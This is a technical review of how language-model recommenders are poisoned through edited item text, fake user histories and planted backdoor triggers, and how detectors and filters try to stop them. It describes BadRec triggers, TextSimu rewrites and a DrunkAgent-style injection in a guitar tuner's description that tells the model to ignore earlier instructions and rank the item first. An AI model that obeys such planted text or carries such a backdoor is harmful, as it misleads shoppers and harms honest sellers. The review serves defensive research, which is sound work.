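# Defenses against textual and fine-tuning poisoning of language-model recommenders

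## How language-model recommenders are poisoned and where a defense can act

A recommender system chooses items from a catalogue, such as products, films or videos, and orders them for each user. A language-model recommender gives a language model the user's past choices and the items on offer as text, and the model ranks the items or names one. Companies already run such systems. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among them. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker at Netflix that turns a member's history and the item metadata into a single text sequence before scoring the catalogue.

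Sellers and creators write much of the text that language-model recommenders use, and platforms train the models on records of what users did. Outsiders can exploit both to push an item up the ranking. In textual poisoning, an attacker changes the item text (the title, description and other words that a seller or creator supplies) so that the recommender favors the item. In fine-tuning poisoning, an attacker adds false user histories or altered items to the training data. Attackers usually aim to show a chosen item to more users than would otherwise see it, which is called a promotion attack.

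### From a shopping history to a recommendation

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) gives the example of a small clothing shop. A user's interaction history is the ordered list of their clicks, purchases or ratings, and in this example the user has clicked on a shirt and then a bag. The shop's software inserts these titles and the titles of candidate items, including a cap and a pair of pants, into a fixed question about which item the user will like next. The shop's records show that the user clicked on the pants next, so that title is the correct answer.

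Recommenders use different prompt templates. *TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) prompts the model about one item at a time, for example asking for a yes or no on whether a user who liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars* will enjoy *Iron Man*. The shopping recommender in *Learning to Shop Like Humans* (2025) labels each candidate with a letter and ranks the candidates by the score the model gives each letter. All of these designs put the seller's own words in the model's input.

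General-purpose language models do this job badly. When Bao and colleagues tried several without further training, the results were close to coin tossing. Developers therefore fine-tune: they continue training an existing model on many pairs of a prompt *X* and a right answer *Y*. If the answer consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, fine-tuning looks for the weights Θ that minimize the loss

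$$L(X,Y) = -\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|}\log p_\Theta(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t}),$$

summed over all pairs. Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the right answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the answer is one token long. If the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9 it is 0.11. TALLRec keeps this cheap with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, about a thousandth of the full parameter count.

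This loss treats a pair from a fake account exactly like a pair from a customer. Pairs whose answer has a low probability under the current model change the weights most, and an item that nobody has been buying usually has a low probability.

An older kind of recommender identifies items only by number. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each user and each item and computes a score *f*(*u*, *i*) from the two, often their inner product (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*). One common training loss is −log σ(*f*(*u*, *i*⁺) − *f*(*u*, *i*⁻)), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The loss falls as the item the user chose, *i*⁺, scores further above one the user did not choose, *i*⁻. Such a system might represent the film *Titanic* as "14", an example from *LLaRA* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2023). If a seller renames item 14, its vector stays the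 same, because only interactions, real or fake, can change it.

The same design has little data on a cold-start item, a new item with few or no interactions. Text helps with such items and also when training data are scarce. With 256 training examples on films, TALLRec reached an AUC of 72 (the percentage of cases in which a liked item scores above a disliked one), against at most 54 for the number-only recommenders in the comparison. Liao and colleagues combine the two designs by putting each item's title and learned vector side by side in the prompt, so both a seller's words and a fake user's clicks can influence the recommendations.

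### Three attacks

The seller of the cap can also attack without altering the training data, by editing the title after the platform has finished fine-tuning. Every later prompt that includes the cap among its candidates then contains the new words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on a catalogue of Amazon beauty products in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*. Replacing a few words in a title with near-synonyms raised the share of users who had the item in their top 50 from 0.46% to 2.84% on average, while overall recommendation quality hardly changed.

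Such results depend heavily on what the seller can see. The word-swapping method tried about 104 variants per title and read the model's output scores after each one. Real shops do not publish those scores, and the paper acknowledges that querying a large live system is hard. Asking ChatGPT for a more attractive title, without querying the recommender, produced a gain of 27% on the same catalogue, compared with more than 500% for the word swaps.

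Altered text can also enter training. Platforms fine-tune again as new data arrive, and the edited title then appears in the history of everyone who clicked on the cap, so one edit serves for both attacks. Its effect may not carry over, though. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose own attack in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* pairs rewritten titles with fake accounts, also fine-tuned a recommender on titles altered by the same word-swapping method. On beauty products, the targets' share of top-50 lists fell from 0.032% to 0.016%. The comparison with the earlier experiment only suggests that a title tuned to one fixed model can lose its effect once the model has trained on it, because the counts are tiny and the recommender and choice of target items differ.

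People inside the training process can do much more. Ning and colleagues imagine an engineer at the platform, or a contractor that trains the model, who plants a backdoor. This is a learned rule that makes the model recommend any item whose text contains a certain string, called the trigger. The insider adds a string such as "5v" to some titles, has fake users choose those items, and later sells the string to merchants, who append it to their own listings ("Camera_5v"). Merchants can use the trigger without the insider's access to the model and the data.

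Finally, an attacker can poison a recommender with fake user histories, without changing any text. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who runs fake accounts, can read the catalogue and can query the recommender for its top results, but cannot see the weights, real users' histories or overall popularity figures. The researchers made 1% of the training histories fake. When each fake history was a random list ending in the target item, the share of top-ten lists containing the target rose by 0.1 percentage points on a catalogue of industrial products. When the fake histories placed a chosen popular item directly before the target, that share rose by 43.3 points among users whose latest choice was the popular item.

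This result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding by Zhang, Liu and colleagues that fake users barely affected a text-reading recommender. They used fake users to try to promote the target to everybody, whereas the successful fake histories tied the target to one context, and the researchers measured success only in that context.

Researchers disagree about how many fake accounts an attacker can realistically create. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, consider even 0.1% of all users impractical, which is one reason their own attack, TextSimu, only rewrites text. Zhao and colleagues allow 2%. Tests at 2% may measure a defense against an attack that a large platform never faces, but on a small marketplace 2% could be a few dozen accounts.

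### Five points of defense

Between the seller's listing form and the user's screen, a platform can act in five places.

The earliest defense is a listing check, which inspects the text when a seller submits or edits it. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model compares the text with written rules and with stored examples of honest and manipulated listings. The next defense is a training-data filter, which drops suspicious accounts, histories or items before fine-tuning, or gives them less weight.

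The third place a defense can act is the training method. In adversarial training, developers alter the training inputs in whatever way most harms the current model, so that it learns to resist such changes.

After training, input cleaning (also called purification) deletes, replaces or rewrites suspicious text before the recommender reads it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct each title. For titles attacked with typos, the share of users who saw the item fell from 2.13% to 0.59%, close to the 0.46% before the attack. For titles attacked with word swaps, it fell only from 2.84% to 2.01%, presumably because the new words are spelled correctly and fit the context. Ning and colleagues instead remove flagged items from the candidates entirely.

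The last place a defense can act is the ranking rule. A platform can limit how far text moves a score. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for new short videos that scores each video from its frames and lets the cover and title add only a small, capped correction. A platform can also use smoothing, which means running the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and taking a vote among the outputs.

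A defense that works against one attack can be useless against another because of where it acts. The table shows where each defense has something to act on, though it may still fail there.

| Point of defense | Text altered only at recommendation time | Altered text in training | Fake histories in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training-data filter | No | Yes | Yes |
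| Training method | If training includes similar edits | If it limits the pull of bad examples | If it limits the pull of bad examples |
| Input cleaning | Yes | Yes, by taking a trigger out of the prompt | No, if the item's text is honest |
| Ranking rule that caps text | Yes, up to the cap | In part | No |

Yang and colleagues point out that most older defenses for recommenders filter interactions, but the attack in the second row edits a title after training and leaves no unusual interaction to find. By contrast, the *AlignPoison* attack leaves the target's listing entirely accurate. An insider who controls fine-tuning can switch off the second and third defenses, leaving only those that operate outside the training process.

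### Measures and costs

Researchers mainly use two metrics to measure recommendation quality, the hit ratio (H@k) and NDCG@k. The hit ratio is the share of users whose top *k* recommendations include the correct item. NDCG@k also accounts for the item's position. When there is one correct item and it appears at rank *r* within the top *k*, the user's score is 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. If the item ranks below *k*, the score is 0. To measure an attack, researchers often compute the same metrics with the attacker's item in place of the correct one, so a high hit ratio then means that many users are recommended the attacker's item.

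The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the recommender recommends the attacker's item. It needs a baseline because a clean model would recommend some of these items anyway; the *AlignPoison* study subtracts a clean model's rate on the same histories. It should also be reported with a measure of recommendation quality. In one of Ning and colleagues' tests on music data, a planted trigger succeeded in 99% of cases, while the hit ratio (H@1) on ordinary inputs was 0.50, compared with 0.48 before the poisoning. Monitoring the hit ratio alone would not have revealed this attack.

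The two basic measures of a detector are its detection rate, the share of manipulated items it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of honest items it flags. On Amazon listings, GuardAgent had a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 3%. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, had a false-positive rate of 1% but caught only 2% of the manipulated titles.

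Wrongly flagging 3% of honest listings is a small problem in a test set with equal numbers of honest and manipulated listings, but a larger one in a shop where only 100 of 100,000 listings are manipulated. At the same rates, the detector would flag 88 manipulated listings and about 3,000 honest ones, or 34 honest listings for each manipulated one. What the shop does with flagged listings therefore matters a great deal. Human review costs money, whereas removing a listing from the candidates reduces an honest seller's sales.

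Harm to honest sellers is one of two drawbacks of any defense, and it can occur even without a detector. Wang, Cao and colleagues tested what happens when a creator merely repeats a video's own title on its cover. The video dropped 10 percentile places in the undefended system. It dropped 40 under a version of adversarial training that penalized only score increases after an edit, because the model had learned to give edited items lower scores in general.

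The other drawback is lower recommendation quality. In the same study, an adversarial-training method named AMR cut the attacker's average gain from 29.2 percentile places to 2.4, but NDCG@10 fell by 36%. Few platforms would accept that trade-off. A defense is hard to judge unless both drawbacks are reported, since a recommender that ranked items at random would resist every promotion attack.

### What each kind of evidence can show

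The research on defenses rests on four kinds of evidence, and they support claims of different strength.

A labeled detection test measures how often a detector misclassifies texts in a set that researchers already know to be manipulated or honest. It does not measure how much exposure items gain from the manipulated texts the detector misses, which may be the most effective ones.

In an experiment on a poisoned recommender, researchers attack a working model, apply the defense, and measure the attacker's success and the recommendation quality before and after. The result applies to the attack they used, and a modest change in the attack can undo it. When Wang, Cao and colleagues tested AMR against edits using keywords and fonts they had held out of the original attack, the gain was 18.9 places, compared with 17.9 for the same system without a defense.

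A certificate is a proved limit on what any attack of a stated kind and size can achieve, including attacks that nobody has thought of. The cap in the short-video system provides one, because no edit to the cover or title can move a video's score by more than a fixed amount. The certificate covers only those edits, so it does not apply to a creator who changes the video itself or runs fake accounts. A limit can also be correct but so loose that it rules out very little.

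Where no proof exists, the most demanding test of a defense uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack to evade it. This is stricter than testing with an attack that is new to the defense. GuardAgent caught every instance of an attack method that was absent from its stored examples, but that method was designed to fool recommenders, and Yang and colleagues ran it with its original settings, so nobody was trying to evade GuardAgent. The experiment did not test a seller who could submit drafts, see which ones GuardAgent rejected and rewrite them accordingly. Even if a defense stopped such a seller in a test, the result would cover only the search that the researchers ran, with its limited number of attempts and permitted edits.

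## Experiments that test whether detectors recognize manipulated item text

Researchers usually build labeled detection tests by manipulating some listings and mixing them with untouched ones. The survey of trustworthy recommendation by Wang and colleagues gives two examples of detectors built on language models: RewriteDetection, which checks for promotional rewriting, and P-Scanner, which checks for planted triggers. GuardAgent covers a wider range of edits than RewriteDetection. Both do well on their own test sets, but partly because of features of those test sets that a real shop would not have.

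### A rewriting attack and the detector built for it

*ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang et al.) proposes RewriteDetection to detect TextSimu, an attack introduced in the same paper. In TextSimu, language-model agents rewrite an unpopular item's listing to resemble those of popular items. The attacker finds the 50 popular items whose texts are most similar to the target's and extracts 20 keywords from them. Agents with five sales personas each write a version, and another prompt merges the versions. The agents then revise the merged text over several rounds, using the recommender's response to each draft.

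On beauty products, the finished texts put the target items in the top 50 for 2.8% to 7.4% of users, depending on the recommender. Before the attack, the items had almost no chance of appearing there. Swapping words for synonyms, an attack that makes much smaller changes, put them in the top 50 for at most 0.12% of users in the same experiment.

In the paper's worked example, the agents expand a listing for a three-pack of lavender soap from 40 words to more than 100. They call the soap handcrafted and describe a "quad-milling" process, but nothing in the original listing supports either claim. They took the milling from the listing of a French soap they were imitating.

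RewriteDetection adapts DNA-GPT, a general method for detecting machine-written text. As *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) describes it, DNA-GPT cuts a text at the midpoint, has a model write a new second half from the first, and compares the *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in the new and original second halves. Language models tend to continue a given opening in similar words each time, so the new half should resemble the original more closely if a model also wrote the original.

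RewriteDetection likewise cuts a listing into a first part *x* and a second part *y*. Gemma-2B, a small open model, reads *x* and writes *K* different continuations *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*ₖ. For each continuation and each length *n*, the detector computes the share of the real text's *n*-grams that the continuation reproduces:

$$o_n(k) = \frac{|G_n(y)\cap G_n(\hat y_k)|}{|G_n(y)|},$$

where *G*ₙ is the set of *n*-grams in a text. The word-overlap score, *S*_A, adds up these shares over a range of lengths and averages the totals over the *K* continuations. Suppose the real second part is "a smooth rich lather" and the model writes "a smooth creamy lather". The real text contains three word pairs, and one of them ("a smooth") also occurs in the continuation, so this continuation contributes 1/3 for *n* = 2. It contributes nothing for *n* = 3, because neither of the three-word runs matches.

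High overlap only suggests that a language model wrote the listing. A second score therefore measures how the recommendations change when the platform replaces the real second part with each continuation:

$$S_R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|R(y)-R(\hat y_k)|}{R_{\text{all}}}.$$

*R* is the number of times the recommender recommends the item with the given text, and *R*-all is the total number of recommendations for all items. Wang and colleagues reason that a new item with ordinary text should get an ordinary number of recommendations. A large change after the replacement suggests that the original wording inflated the count. The final score is *S* = *S*_A + β*S*_R, where β is the weight on *S*_R, and the detector flags the listing if *S* exceeds 0.1.

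The two scores differ greatly in size. *S*_A can exceed 1 because it adds up several fractions. If *R*-all counts every place in every user's top 50, *S*_R is at most 0.02, which an item reaches only if every user sees it. An item that TextSimu has pushed to 7.4% of users would get at most about 0.0015, so β would have to be about 67 for it to reach the threshold on *S*_R alone. The paper gives no value for β and reports results only for the combined score. Word overlap may therefore account for nearly all of the detector's success.

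*S*_R also takes a lot of computation, because the platform has to rescore the item for every user, once per continuation. With five continuations and the 640,066 users in the paper's office-products data, that is 3.2 million scores for one listing. Checking only new and edited listings, or only a sample of users, would reduce the computation.

Wang and colleagues tested RewriteDetection on TextSimu rewrites in three Amazon categories. They report precision, the share of flagged texts that are manipulated, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. RewriteDetection had an F1 of 0.93 on beauty products, 0.95 on musical instruments and 0.96 on office products. Gemma-2B and another small model, ChatGLM2-6B, scored between 0.64 and 0.70 when classifying the texts without training for the task, and between 0.85 and 0.88 after fine-tuning on labeled examples.

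The untuned models' scores are worse than they look, because a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts in a test are manipulated. The paper's comparison with random guessing at 50% suggests that its tests have this split. If so, RewriteDetection's precision and detection rate would imply that it flagged between 5% and 7% of the honest listings.

### Honest sellers who write with language models

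In this experiment, a language model wrote every manipulated text. The honest listings come from an Amazon dataset that predates ChatGPT, so people presumably wrote them. A detector could score well by recognizing machine writing, or perhaps by measuring length, without recognizing manipulation.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call this kind of shortcut a spurious correlation. Their example is a network intrusion detector trained on data in which most attacks come from one region. The detector may learn to recognize the region's addresses and miss the same attack from elsewhere. They found the problem in a fifth of the 30 security papers they reviewed.

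The shortcut matters more now that honest sellers use language models too. Amazon reports that more than 900,000 sellers have used its tools for generating listings, and that they accept the generated text with few or no edits about 90% of the time. eMarketer's *Amazon uses AI to make its marketplace more efficient* puts the number of sellers at 1.3 million. Marketplace Pulse's *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI* reports that 63.5% of marketplace sellers in a 2026 survey used AI to optimize their listings.

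Some of this honest rewriting closely resembles the attack. Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* describes a tool that continuously analyzes live listings and suggests new titles and descriptions based on how customers shop. TextSimu also rewrites listings in words that have worked for other items. The clearest difference in the soap example is that the attack invents facts, and neither *S*_A nor *S*_R checks facts.

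It is hard to predict how many honest listings *S*_A would flag on a current shopping site, because DNA-GPT's accuracy depends on knowing how the text was produced, and a platform doesn't know the seller's prompt or settings. *ExaGPT* (2025), which used DNA-GPT as a comparison, gave it the original prompt and the same temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks words) that had produced the text. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports "quite poor" results for the method unless the writing model had kept to its most likely words.

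RewriteDetection caught TextSimu's attack texts even though GPT-4o mini wrote them and the detector used Gemma-2B to write the continuations. TextSimu's texts may be unusually easy to continue, since they are long and repeat words from the title. Machine-written listings from honest sellers could be easier or harder to continue, and the number of honest sellers flagged might depend mostly on which writing tool they use.

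In principle *S*_R could protect these sellers, because an honest rewrite should not change the recommendations much. But language models may favor text simply because a machine wrote it. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had eight models choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model. Seven of the eight chose GPT-4's version in 79% to 96% of cases, while the eighth, the small Qwen1.5-4B, showed almost no preference. Human research assistants chose GPT-4's version only 28% of the time. The models' preference for text by the weaker GPT-3.5 was much smaller.

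If recommenders share this preference, *S*_R could penalize honest sellers. A listing written by a strong model might lose recommendations when Gemma-2B rewrites half of it, while a plain listing written by a person might gain some. Either change would raise the score because the formula uses the absolute difference. Laurito and colleagues tested general-purpose models that choose between two texts, so a recommender fine-tuned on customers' choices may behave differently. RewriteDetection needs a test on honest listings that sellers wrote with current tools.

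### A detector that learns rules from its mistakes

Yang and colleagues built GuardAgent to find wording that looks like an attempt at promotion. It uses written rules, which it revises as it learns, and does not try to determine who wrote the text.

Training starts with a short list of rules, drafted by a language model, that describe signs of manipulation such as exaggerated claims and odd spelling. GPT-3.5 then receives pairs of texts, one honest and one manipulated, and has to pick the manipulated one and explain the choice. When GPT-3.5 picks wrongly, GuardAgent stores the pair with the mistaken explanation.

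After three such errors, GPT-5 reviews them together. Within each pair, it looks for what made the honest text seem suspicious and for signs in the manipulated text that are missing from the explanation. It then compares the three pairs, giving more weight to signs that recur in the manipulated texts and less to those that are common in honest ones, such as ordinary marketing phrases. Its instructions are to add new rules only when refining existing ones is insufficient.

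After training, GuardAgent judges one text at a time. It retrieves the three most similar training examples, with their correct labels, as precedents. GPT-5 compares the new text with the rules and the precedents, answers yes or no, and names the rules that led to the decision, so a seller or reviewer can see why the system flagged a listing.

Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on musical instrument titles from Amazon and business listings from Yelp. They used six attacks from *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, by Zhang and colleagues. The table shows how each attack changed an electric guitar set's title, which originally contained the words "Full Size Beginner". The last column gives the average change in exposure that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same attacks on beauty products.

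| Attack | Change to the guitar title | Change in exposure, beauty products |
|---|---|---|
| DeepwordBug (typos) | "Full SCze Bginner" | +365% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | "Full Si-ze Beginn-er" | +261% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | "Full Waist Beginning" | +520% |
| BertAttack (words that fit the context) | "Full gauge and" | +490% |
| TrivialInsertion (positive words or exclamation marks) | "!" at the end | −15% |
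| ChatGPTAttack (full rewrite) | "Top-notch" in place of the brand name | +27% |

The researchers used 70% of the examples for training and 30% for testing, with equal numbers of honest and manipulated texts. They kept only attacks after which the recommender showed the item to more users. This excludes harmless edits, but it makes the labels depend on a change in exposure that GuardAgent cannot observe. For example, adding an exclamation mark to a title lowers exposure on average, and a title edited this way counts as manipulated only if that item's exposure rose.

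All six attacks appeared in both the training and test examples, so the main results measure how well GuardAgent recognizes new examples of attacks it was trained on. The next table compares GuardAgent with simpler detectors on the same texts.

| Detector | Amazon, detection rate | Amazon, false-positive rate | Yelp, detection rate | Yelp, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
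| Language model, fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model, random examples | 69% | 5% | 54% | 2% |
| Language model, similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned classifier (RoBERTa) | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

Most of the improvement over a model given only instructions comes from showing the model similar labeled examples. GuardAgent's rules raise the detection rate by another 9 percentage points on Amazon but only 3 on Yelp, where they mainly reduce false alarms.

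Reviewing errors in batches was essential to GuardAgent's performance. Without batches, its detection rate fell to 67% on Amazon and 49% on Yelp, below the 79% and 65% it reached with precedents and no rules. A rule based on a single mistake probably fits that mistake too closely and causes errors in other cases.

GuardAgent was good at detecting typos, stray punctuation and sentence-level changes, and worst at detecting word swaps, especially on Yelp. Yang and colleagues suggest that a synonym often seems plausible because titles vary so much, and that business names vary even more than product titles. Word swaps were also the attacks that increased items' exposure the most in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

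As a rough calculation, suppose the Amazon test contained equal numbers of all six attacks, and every manipulated title that GuardAgent missed was a word swap. Missing 12% of all manipulated titles would then mean missing 36% of the word swaps. If the attacks gained exposure in the proportions shown for beauty products, the missed titles would account for about 22% of the extra exposure. The assumption about the misses is extreme, but under a milder one the detection rate would still overstate how much promotion the detector prevents.

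### Why perplexity fails on product titles

The perplexity detector in the table missed almost everything, although perplexity is a common way to search for manipulated prompts. For a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where *p* is a language model's token probability, as in the fine-tuning loss. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Typos and random strings have low probabilities, so they raise the perplexity of an ordinary sentence sharply.

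Language models predict even unmanipulated product titles poorly, because the titles string together brand names, sizes and accessories rather than forming ordinary sentences. Using GPT-Neo, Zhang and colleagues found that unmanipulated titles had an average perplexity of 612 for beauty products, 2,159 for sports goods and 4,060 for toys.

Some of the attacks made titles easier to predict. ChatGPT's rewrites lowered the average in all three categories, and for toys it fell by half, to 1,967. Synonym swaps lowered it for toys and sports goods and raised it only for beauty products. Typos raised it in every category, to 8,581 for toys, but unaltered titles vary so widely that many presumably reach similar values.

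A platform that uses perplexity as a detector flags titles whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to flag fewer than 1% of honest texts. Because the perplexity of honest titles varies so widely, the threshold had to be so high that nearly all manipulated titles also fell below it. Detection rates were hardly better than those from flagging 1% of titles at random. A lower threshold would catch more typos but also cause more false alarms, and it would not help against fluent rewrites, which have lower perplexity than the honest originals.

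### An attack that was absent from training

GuardAgent detected 100% of DrunkAgent attacks with almost no false alarms, although its training examples did not include that attack. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the GuardAgent paper, describes DrunkAgent. The attack targets recommender agents, in which a language model keeps written notes about users and items and updates them after each interaction. The attacker adds a promotional passage to an item's description, along with instructions meant to stop the agent from updating its notes on the item.

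The DrunkAgent paper describes the added text as hard to notice because it had lower perplexity than the text from the other attacks compared. Paraphrasing the description with another language model did not stop the attack. GuardAgent still caught every case.

In the GuardAgent paper's example, the description of a guitar tuner contains "Task complete" and a row of exclamation marks, followed by an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. It also announces a new task with capital letters and hash signs, and says the tuner "merits the top ranking". Any shopper who read this would notice something wrong. GuardAgent cites the punctuation, the capitals and the claim about ranking in its explanation. The attacks on titles had already given GuardAgent examples of odd punctuation and promotional wording.

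A text can have low perplexity and still look absurd in a product listing. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and stock phrases and repeated exclamation marks are easy to predict wherever they appear.

The honest texts in this test may also have been unusually easy to recognize. The honest description in the paper's example gives only the product's name and category. Real sellers write descriptions full of superlatives and capital letters, which would be harder to tell from an attack. The result shows that rules learned from manipulated titles can also detect a conspicuous attack on descriptions.

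### A thousand manipulated listings in a million

If sellers manipulated only one listing in a thousand, most of GuardAgent's flags would fall on honest sellers. At the rates measured on Amazon data, it would produce 880 correct flags and 29,970 false ones in a shop with 1,000,000 items, 1,000 of them manipulated, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. On the balanced test set, 97% were correct.

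In general, if a share π of items is manipulated, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With GuardAgent's Amazon rates, precision is 77% if sellers have manipulated one listing in ten and 23% if they have manipulated one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, the Yelp rates give a precision of 6%, which is higher than the Amazon rates would give because the lower false-positive rate outweighs the lower detection rate. Nobody knows the true share of manipulated listings in any large shop, so precision could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

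Arp and colleagues warn about this in security research generally. They simulated a detector for a setting where one case in a hundred is an attack. A standard plot of detection rate against false-positive rate looked excellent, but the detector's precision was too low for many practical uses.

In the shop with 1,000 manipulated items, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the detector on roughly 3,400 honest listings without one false alarm. The GuardAgent paper rounds its rates to whole percentages, so it would report both 0.09% and 0.4% as 0%.

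To limit the harm from false alarms, Yang and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions. Reviewing all 30,850 flags at two minutes each would take about 1,000 hours. A shop could probably do that once, but sellers edit their listings all the time, so it would have to repeat the work. Reviewing only the flagged items whose recommendations had recently jumped in number would save time and focus on the most harmful cases, but it could miss items that rise slowly.

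Human review could also supply the correct answers that GuardAgent needs for training. After each training decision, the system is told which text in the pair was manipulated, which the researchers knew because they had made the changes themselves. A platform sees only the listing the seller submitted and often has no untouched version to compare it with. Arp and colleagues note that many security problems lack reliable labels and recommend checking false alarms or a random sample by hand. Yang and colleagues plan to study learning from weaker feedback in future work.

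Reviewers who look only at flagged listings will find the false alarms but none of the misses. In the example, GuardAgent would miss 120 manipulated items among 969,150 unflagged ones, or about one in 8,000. A reviewer who checked 10,000 unflagged listings at random would expect to find one or two. The platform would learn little about its detection rate, and the system would have few misses to improve its rules with. The platform could manipulate some listings itself and check whether the detector flags them, as the researchers did, but this would test only attacks its own staff had thought of.

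Even a careful reviewer may not know what counts as manipulation. Garbled words and hidden instructions are easy to judge, but the ChatGPT rewrites are harder because one of the prompts Zhang and colleagues used asks a "marketing expert" for a title more attractive to customers. An honest seller could use the same prompt and get the same title, and the GuardAgent test would label that title as malicious if the item's exposure rose. A reviewer could instead check whether the listing is accurate. The soap listing would probably fail, since nothing in the original suggests that it is quad-milled, but a synonym swap that changes no facts would pass.

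## Experiments on recommenders with a planted trigger

Ning and colleagues tested defenses on a working recommender, LLaRA, instead of a labeled set of texts. LLaRA, designed by Liao and colleagues, combines titles with learned vectors. Ning's team planted a backdoor with the BadRec attack, applied each defense, and measured how often the recommender still chose the attacker's item. Their own defense, P-Scanner, stopped the attack completely in one test, but it also reduced the recommender's correct recommendations by about a fifth. P-Scanner did much worse when the trigger was an ordinary word.

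### How BadRec plants the trigger

In BadRec, the attacker adds a trigger to the titles of some items and has fake users choose those items. Each fake history becomes a training pair. One title in the prompt's list of candidates contains the trigger, and the "correct" answer is that title. The platform then fine-tunes on the honest and fake pairs together, which means minimizing

$$\sum_{(X,Y)\in D_{\text{honest}}} L(X,Y)+\sum_{(X,Y)\in D_{\text{fake}}} L(g(X,t),\,g(Y,t)).$$

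Here *L* is the usual fine-tuning loss, *t* is the trigger, and *g* adds the trigger to the chosen item's title. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the same kind of function to describe backdoors in language models in general.

If the fake users choose varied items after varied histories, the trigger is the only feature that all the fake answers share. The model can lower the second sum by learning to pick whichever title contains the trigger. This rule does not raise the first sum, because honest titles don't contain the trigger. That explains why the hit ratio on ordinary inputs stayed normal while the attack succeeded in 99% of cases.

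Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for the attack to work. In the Last.fm music data, that is only about ten listening histories, since Liao and colleagues count 1,220 and use 80% of them for training. On a platform with ten million users, 1% would be 100,000 accounts. The experiment does not show whether an attacker there would need to poison 1% of the accounts or only about ten.

### P-Scanner

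P-Scanner is a language model fine-tuned to recognize titles that contain a trigger. The platform does not know the real trigger, so it has no labeled examples to train on. Ning and colleagues create substitutes in a loop:

1. A second language model writes many different triggers, which go into honest titles.
2. The scanner learns to tell the altered titles from the untouched ones.
3. The second model learns to write triggers that the scanner misses.
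4. The scanner trains on the new triggers, and the loop continues.

After training, the platform runs the scanner on the candidate items and removes every flagged item before the recommender chooses. The loop should keep the scanner from merely memorizing a few strings, but it can only prepare the scanner for triggers that resemble something the second model has written.

P-Scanner does not change the recommender, so the backdoor stays in the model. If the scanner catches a share *d* of the titles with a trigger, and the backdoor succeeds with probability *a* when a title gets through, the attack success rate is (1 − *d*)*a*. With *a* at 0.99, a scanner that catches 90% of these titles still lets the attack succeed about 10% of the time. If a developer reuses the model in another service without the scanner, that service is exposed to the full attack.

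Other researchers try to remove the backdoor itself. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, add their own trigger during training so that the model represents it and the attacker's trigger in the same way. Further training then breaks that shared representation. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also plants a harmless backdoor to remove an unknown one. Both methods are for general language models. The 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation by Wang and colleagues still lists backdoor mitigation for recommenders as future work.

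### Five other defenses

Ning and colleagues compared P-Scanner with random deletion, a safety instruction, ONION, STRIP and paraphrasing. Like P-Scanner, these defenses leave the backdoor in the model and are meant to keep the trigger from activating it.

Random deletion drops some words to try to remove the trigger, but removes legitimate words just as often. If each word has a 20% chance of deletion, a one-word trigger survives 80% of the time, while a five-word title stays intact only 33% of the time. The platform would have to delete 90% of all words to cut the trigger's survival rate to 10%.

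A safety instruction is a sentence in the prompt that warns the model about manipulated items. It might help against text that gives the model orders, like the instructions hidden in the guitar tuner's description, but a trigger such as "5v" contains no order and means nothing suspicious. Fine-tuning has made the model very likely to recommend the item that carries the trigger, and none of the training pairs taught it to answer differently after a warning.

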